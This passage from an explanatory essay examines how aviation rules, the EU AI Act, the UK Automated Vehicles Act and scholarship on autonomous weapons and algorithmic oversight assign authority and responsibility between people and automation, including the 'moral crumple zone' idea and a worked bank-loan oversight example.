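The rule also gives the pilot some legal power to intervene. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that a pilot may break the regulations to deal with an emergency that requires immediate action. But this permission does not remove physical obstacles, and it would not have helped the 737 MAX pilots identify software that was missing from their manual or turn a stabiliser that had become too stiff to move by hand.

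The rule's advantage is that everyone knows before take-off who is responsible. But it makes the pilot responsible even if the cockpit doesn't let them monitor the automation well. Other parts of aviation law, such as the rules on certifying aircraft and training crews, have to ensure that pilots can monitor it.

### Oversight as a legal duty

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI systems between two organisations. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and remain aware of "automation bias". Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority",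 and must support them.

This is close to the set of conditions a useful check must meet. "Authority" in Article 26 means something like the power to intervene, and the duties in Article 14 cover much of the information an overseer needs. But the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch or a minimum time they must have for each decision.

The Act also creates an arrangement that the air traffic simulations left out, in which one agent monitors and another is responsible for the monitoring. An employee oversees the system, but the deployer has the legal duty to provide that oversight. If we count them as separate agents, the monitoring is itself a mismatch, and the deployer has to check that its employees are actually overseeing the system. Uber was in this position with its test drivers, but it rarely reviewed the recordings of them.

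These duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the technical standards are unfinished.

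### Two people for one identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. The rule deliberately adds redundancy by barring a deployer from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

Suppose one person would reject 70 percent of false matches. How much a second person would add depends on how independently the two judge the matches.

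| Arrangement | False matches that get through |
|---|---|
| One person | 30% |
| Two people, with independent errors | 9% |
| Two people, each rejecting a quarter fewer false matches because the other is also checking | 23% |
| Two people, where a fifth of false matches are lookalikes who would fool anyone | 21% |

The third row uses the loss found in experiments on shared monitoring, which involved a different task. Even with that loss, two people let through fewer false matches than one. The word "separately" should help preserve this benefit, especially if the deployer reads it to mean that neither person sees the other's answer.

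The second check also blocks some correct matches. If each person confirms 95 percent of correct matches, both will confirm only about 90 percent of them. Legislators may accept this because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. But the Act lets EU or national law waive the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if applying it would be disproportionate. The second check may therefore be missing in some of the cases where it matters most.

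### Moving responsibility out of the driver's seat

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, a car travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car whose driver has to supervise it doesn't qualify, and its driver remains responsible.

If the government authorises a car as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat, known as the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator instead. The person keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

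If we count the car and the company as separate agents, there is still a mismatch, but the company has to do the monitoring. The person in the car has no formal reason to check the driving, so the operation can no longer rely on that person to catch any errors they would have caught.

The Act tries to make up for this before the car reaches the road by requiring authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". In terms of the break-even example, the law removes the human check in return for a lower error rate, which is sensible if people would have caught few of the errors.

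The car can issue a "transition demand", which gives the user-in-charge a set period to take over, and the immunity ends when that period does. The person then has both authority and responsibility, so the mismatch count is zero, as it was when the autopilot disengaged in icing conditions. Someone who has been reading may still need more time than the law allows to understand the traffic.

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the full Act from the second half of 2027.

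| Law | Who performs the function | Who answers for it | What the law provides for intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation rule | Pilot or automation | Pilot in command | The right to decide, and to break rules in an emergency |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | AI system, with a person overseeing it | Provider for the design, deployer for the use | Overseers who can disregard, reverse or stop the system |
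| UK Act, self-driving car with a user-in-charge | Car | Authorised company, until a handover period ends | Notice and time to take over |

The table covers duties to a regulator and criminal responsibility for driving. Other laws may decide who compensates an injured person.

### When blame exceeds control

A person can be held responsible for a function they had little control over. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's metaphor, the human operator protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame for an accident.

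One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The aircraft was still above 30,000 feet, and lowering the nose would have saved it. But the nose eventually rose so high that the computer classed its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action appeared to cause the problem. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

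News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish argues that the way regulators certify autopilots encourages this focus. Under the certification standards, an autopilot functions correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers how well the pilot and the software work together, so if the pilot then fails to understand the situation, the software has still met its standard and only the pilot is left to blame.

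At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators thought there was too much water in the reactor system, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The operators did make the accident worse, but they were acting on misleading information.

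Some accidents with automation end differently. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of investigation had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

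Elish writes about how the American public assigns blame, rather than about legal liability, and a few famous accidents aren't enough to show how often operators get more than their share of blame. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a longer history, found that the focus stayed on human responsibility as autopilots and cruise control took over human work.

The Uber crash in Tempe is a harder case. When Elish wrote about it, the safety driver was facing possible charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to a felony, according to JURIST's *Level 3 Automated Vehicles and Criminal Law* (2023). She had a better chance to intervene than the Lion Air pilots, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber is still responsible for relying on one person to do a job that people do badly.

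Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, make a legal argument for shifting more responsibility to designers. They compare supervising a car that steers and controls its own speed to working in a team of two in which only the other person has the instructions. The person without the instructions must be ready to finish the job without notice, and takes all the blame if the team fails.

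Canellas and Haga's argument depends on whether the designer could have foreseen the harm. A court may find a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic link between this kind of accident and a precaution the designer didn't take. Canellas and Haga say that nearly 70 years of research on how badly people supervise machines establishes such a link. That research is a persuasive reason for manufacturers to expect inattention, but it doesn't establish which precaution would have prevented a particular crash, which a court would also want to know.

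They also criticize the official levels of driving automation for describing what the car does but not how the driver and car work together. The industry standard that defines the levels imposes no design requirements, so replacing it might not change the cars. But the same criticism applies to mismatch counts, which also leave out how well the agents can work together.

### Counting mismatches in weapons

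In 2016, Canellas and Haga proposed using mismatches to help regulate autonomous weapons. Diplomats had been discussing these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 and had made little progress on four questions: how to define autonomy, how much human control to require, who should be accountable, and how to review new weapons. Canellas and Haga thought that the diplomats lacked a common technical language and that research on function allocation could supply one.

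The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun system that has defended ships since the 1970s, can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and assess whether it has destroyed them. If the system performs these six functions and a commander answers for all of them, there are six mismatches.

Such lists can expose disagreements that vague wording hides. Two groups that wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons had each defined the "meaningful human control" that a lawful weapon would need. One asked for "adequate" information about the context of an attack, and the other for "full" awareness. Canellas and Haga compared both definitions, function by function, with the US Department of Defense's three classes of autonomous weapon. Either definition would have outlawed all three classes, because both required a person to engage targets, a function the department's classes assigned to the weapon.

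The proposal is less convincing as a way to measure a "responsibility gap", where nobody answers for a death that a weapon causes. A mismatch requires someone whose responsibility can be compared with the weapon's authority. In the Phalanx example, six mismatches mean that the commander answers for everything, so there is no gap. A regulator therefore has to look for functions without a responsible person before counting mismatches.

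Canellas and Haga lean towards having fewer mismatches. They describe the earlier cockpit research as trying to minimise the number, and they don't discuss creating mismatches on purpose as a check. But they don't require the fewest possible. They want regulators to find the allocation that produces the desired authority, responsibility and workload, and they recommend all eight metrics from the cockpit research and the five requirements for function allocation. The first requirement, that each agent must be capable of its functions, guards against a design that reduces the number of mismatches by giving agents functions they can't perform.

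For example, a designer could reduce the Phalanx count from six to five by requiring a person to press a button before the weapon fires. The button press could be a real check if the person had a minute to study the target, but a German system for protecting vehicles reacts to incoming missiles in less than 0.4 seconds. Nobody can evaluate a target in that time, so the person would only be approving whatever the machine had selected. People have to control such a weapon earlier, when they decide where and when to switch it on.

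A slower weapon could justify a deliberate mismatch. If software proposes a target and the officer who answers for the attack has an hour and independent intelligence to check the proposal, the officer may catch a mistake that would kill civilians. Having the officer choose the target instead would remove the mismatch, but it would also remove the second opinion unless the software checked the officer's choice.

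Canellas and Haga broadened the argument with four colleagues, including Bhattacharyya, in *Framing Human-Automation Regulation* (Canellas, Miller et al., 2017). They ask what makes human-automation systems complex, how to classify them, how transparent they should be, who should be responsible for their actions and how they fail. The summary of their answers includes a warning against careless assumptions about these systems, but no target for the number of mismatches. Bhattacharyya, at least, had already considered the case for deliberate mismatches in the thesis, finished a year earlier.

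The diplomats have not adopted this approach or any other. They have been talking for more than a dozen years, and there is little chance that states will agree on common measures soon, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). But the need for shared terms has gained support. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Can We Talk About Autonomous Weapons?*, the leader of an expert group convened by an engineering standards body explains that the group listed more than 60 challenges with these weapons, and that its first category was establishing a common language.

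### Whether the law should require a human

Many laws now require a person to oversee an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green found more than 40 policies with this requirement. He argues that people usually can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to use flawed algorithms. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the overseer.

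Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to show evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the plan. These checks would detect an algorithm that is unsuitable for everyone, but they could miss an error in one person's case that appears only after the agency has started using the algorithm.

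Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, had reached a similar conclusion from five case studies. When lawmakers tried to protect a value simply by adding a human to an automated process or removing one, they often left the value less protected. Jones argues that they focused on what the machine could do and ignored how people and machines depend on each other.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that an algorithm is bad at something people are good at, and adds a person. But the person and the algorithm together may have problems that neither has alone. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide which role the human should fill, and they distinguish nine. They don't conclude that the law should stop requiring humans,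 partly because they disagree among themselves about how good human and machine decisions are.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Possible evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | Share of planted errors caught |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Results of realistic drills |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Whether the reasons fit the case |
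| Dignitary | Respect the people whom the decision affects | Whether they could speak to someone who listened |
| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Whether the person could have changed the outcome |
| Stand-in | Show that a human was involved | Very little, since presence is enough |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Delay before an irreversible step |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human in a job | Whether the job still exists |
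| Interface | Help people use the system | Whether users get the help they need |

The roles come from Crootof and colleagues, and the right-hand column lists possible ways for a regulator to test each one. Only the corrective role depends directly on the catch rate. A person in the accountability role can become a moral crumple zone, because a law may put someone in the process mainly so that there is somebody to blame.

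The variety of roles also helps explain why some scholars defend keeping people involved. Crootof and colleagues cite, among others, Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who argues for preserving human judgment, and Frank Pasquale, who suggests that machines that support human decision-makers may serve the rule of law better than machines that replace them. Both wrote before Green published his critique, but their arguments partly answer it. A judge who can explain a decision, or an official who listens to an appeal, may be worth having even if they catch no more errors than the software.

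This defence works only if the person can perform the role. An official who has to approve 500 decisions a day can't give much thought to the reasons for any of them. The defence also doesn't support claims about safety. If an agency keeps a human for the sake of dignity, it shouldn't tell the public that the human will catch the algorithm's mistakes.

Another possible reply to Green is that lawmakers can write better mandates. Crootof and colleagues cited the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act added a requirement that deployers choose competent overseers and support them. This is an improvement, but requiring overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias may do little by itself. The Act doesn't require individual feedback, which improved checking in the experiments on shared monitoring.

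Green's demand for evidence seems right for any human whose job is to catch errors, since an untested mandate could make someone responsible on paper without protecting the public. The demand is harder to apply when the human is there for dignity or legitimacy, which people value for reasons that an accuracy test wouldn't capture. We also can't settle the question by industry, because Jones includes a railway safety law among the failures, while Crootof and colleagues include railways among their examples of successful regulation.

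### What a regulator could ask for

Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, and a loan officer must approve every refusal and is responsible for it. A regulator who counts mismatches will find one here whether or not the officer checks carefully.

The regulator could first ask the bank to state the officer's role, as Crootof and colleagues recommend. An officer meant to catch wrongful refusals needs the applicant's records, while one meant to explain the decision also needs to know why the system made it.

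The bank could then map where agents make choices and who answers for the consequences. *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Waterson, Baber and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying these "decision points" and "responsibility points" as well as allocating functions. The map might show that a manager's target for the number of refusals matters more than anything the officer does. It would also show any choice that nobody answers for.

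Under Canellas and Haga's requirement that agents be capable of all their functions together, the regulator would ask whether the officer has enough time to check the AI's refusals. If the AI refuses 1,000 applications a week and the officer works 40 hours, the officer has 2.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 10 minutes, the officer can check only 240 refusals. If the officer chooses those cases at random, even checks that catch 60 percent of the errors they cover will find only about 14 percent of all wrongful refusals (0.24 × 0.6). The bank would need five officers to check every refusal.

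The bank would have to run a test to get the 60 percent figure. Green's proposal would require the bank to show that its form of oversight works before using the system, and planting known errors among the refusals is one way to do this. The bank could repeat the test later to check whether the officers have become complacent.

Jones's seven principles for automation include comparing different ways to divide the work between people and machines. The bank could try having officers decide first, with the AI flagging possible mistakes, and see which arrangement produces fewer wrongful refusals for the same cost. Jones also asks for a way to detect and correct errors, so that an applicant wrongly refused by both the AI and the officer still has a remedy.

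Regulators could follow Elish's suggestion and reconsider what they certify in systems that hand control back to a person, such as autopilots and self-driving cars. A manufacturer would have to show that ordinary users can take over safely in the time available, as well as that the software gives the required notice. Testing typical drivers, including some who are distracted, would be more informative than testing whether the alarm sounds.

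Finally, the regulator could ask who will bear the consequences when the check fails. If the bank gives its officer 2.4 minutes per case, most of the missed errors result from the bank's staffing decision. Holding the officer responsible for them would give the bank little reason to hire more staff. A rule could instead make the bank responsible unless it can show the officer had the time, information and power to correct the error.
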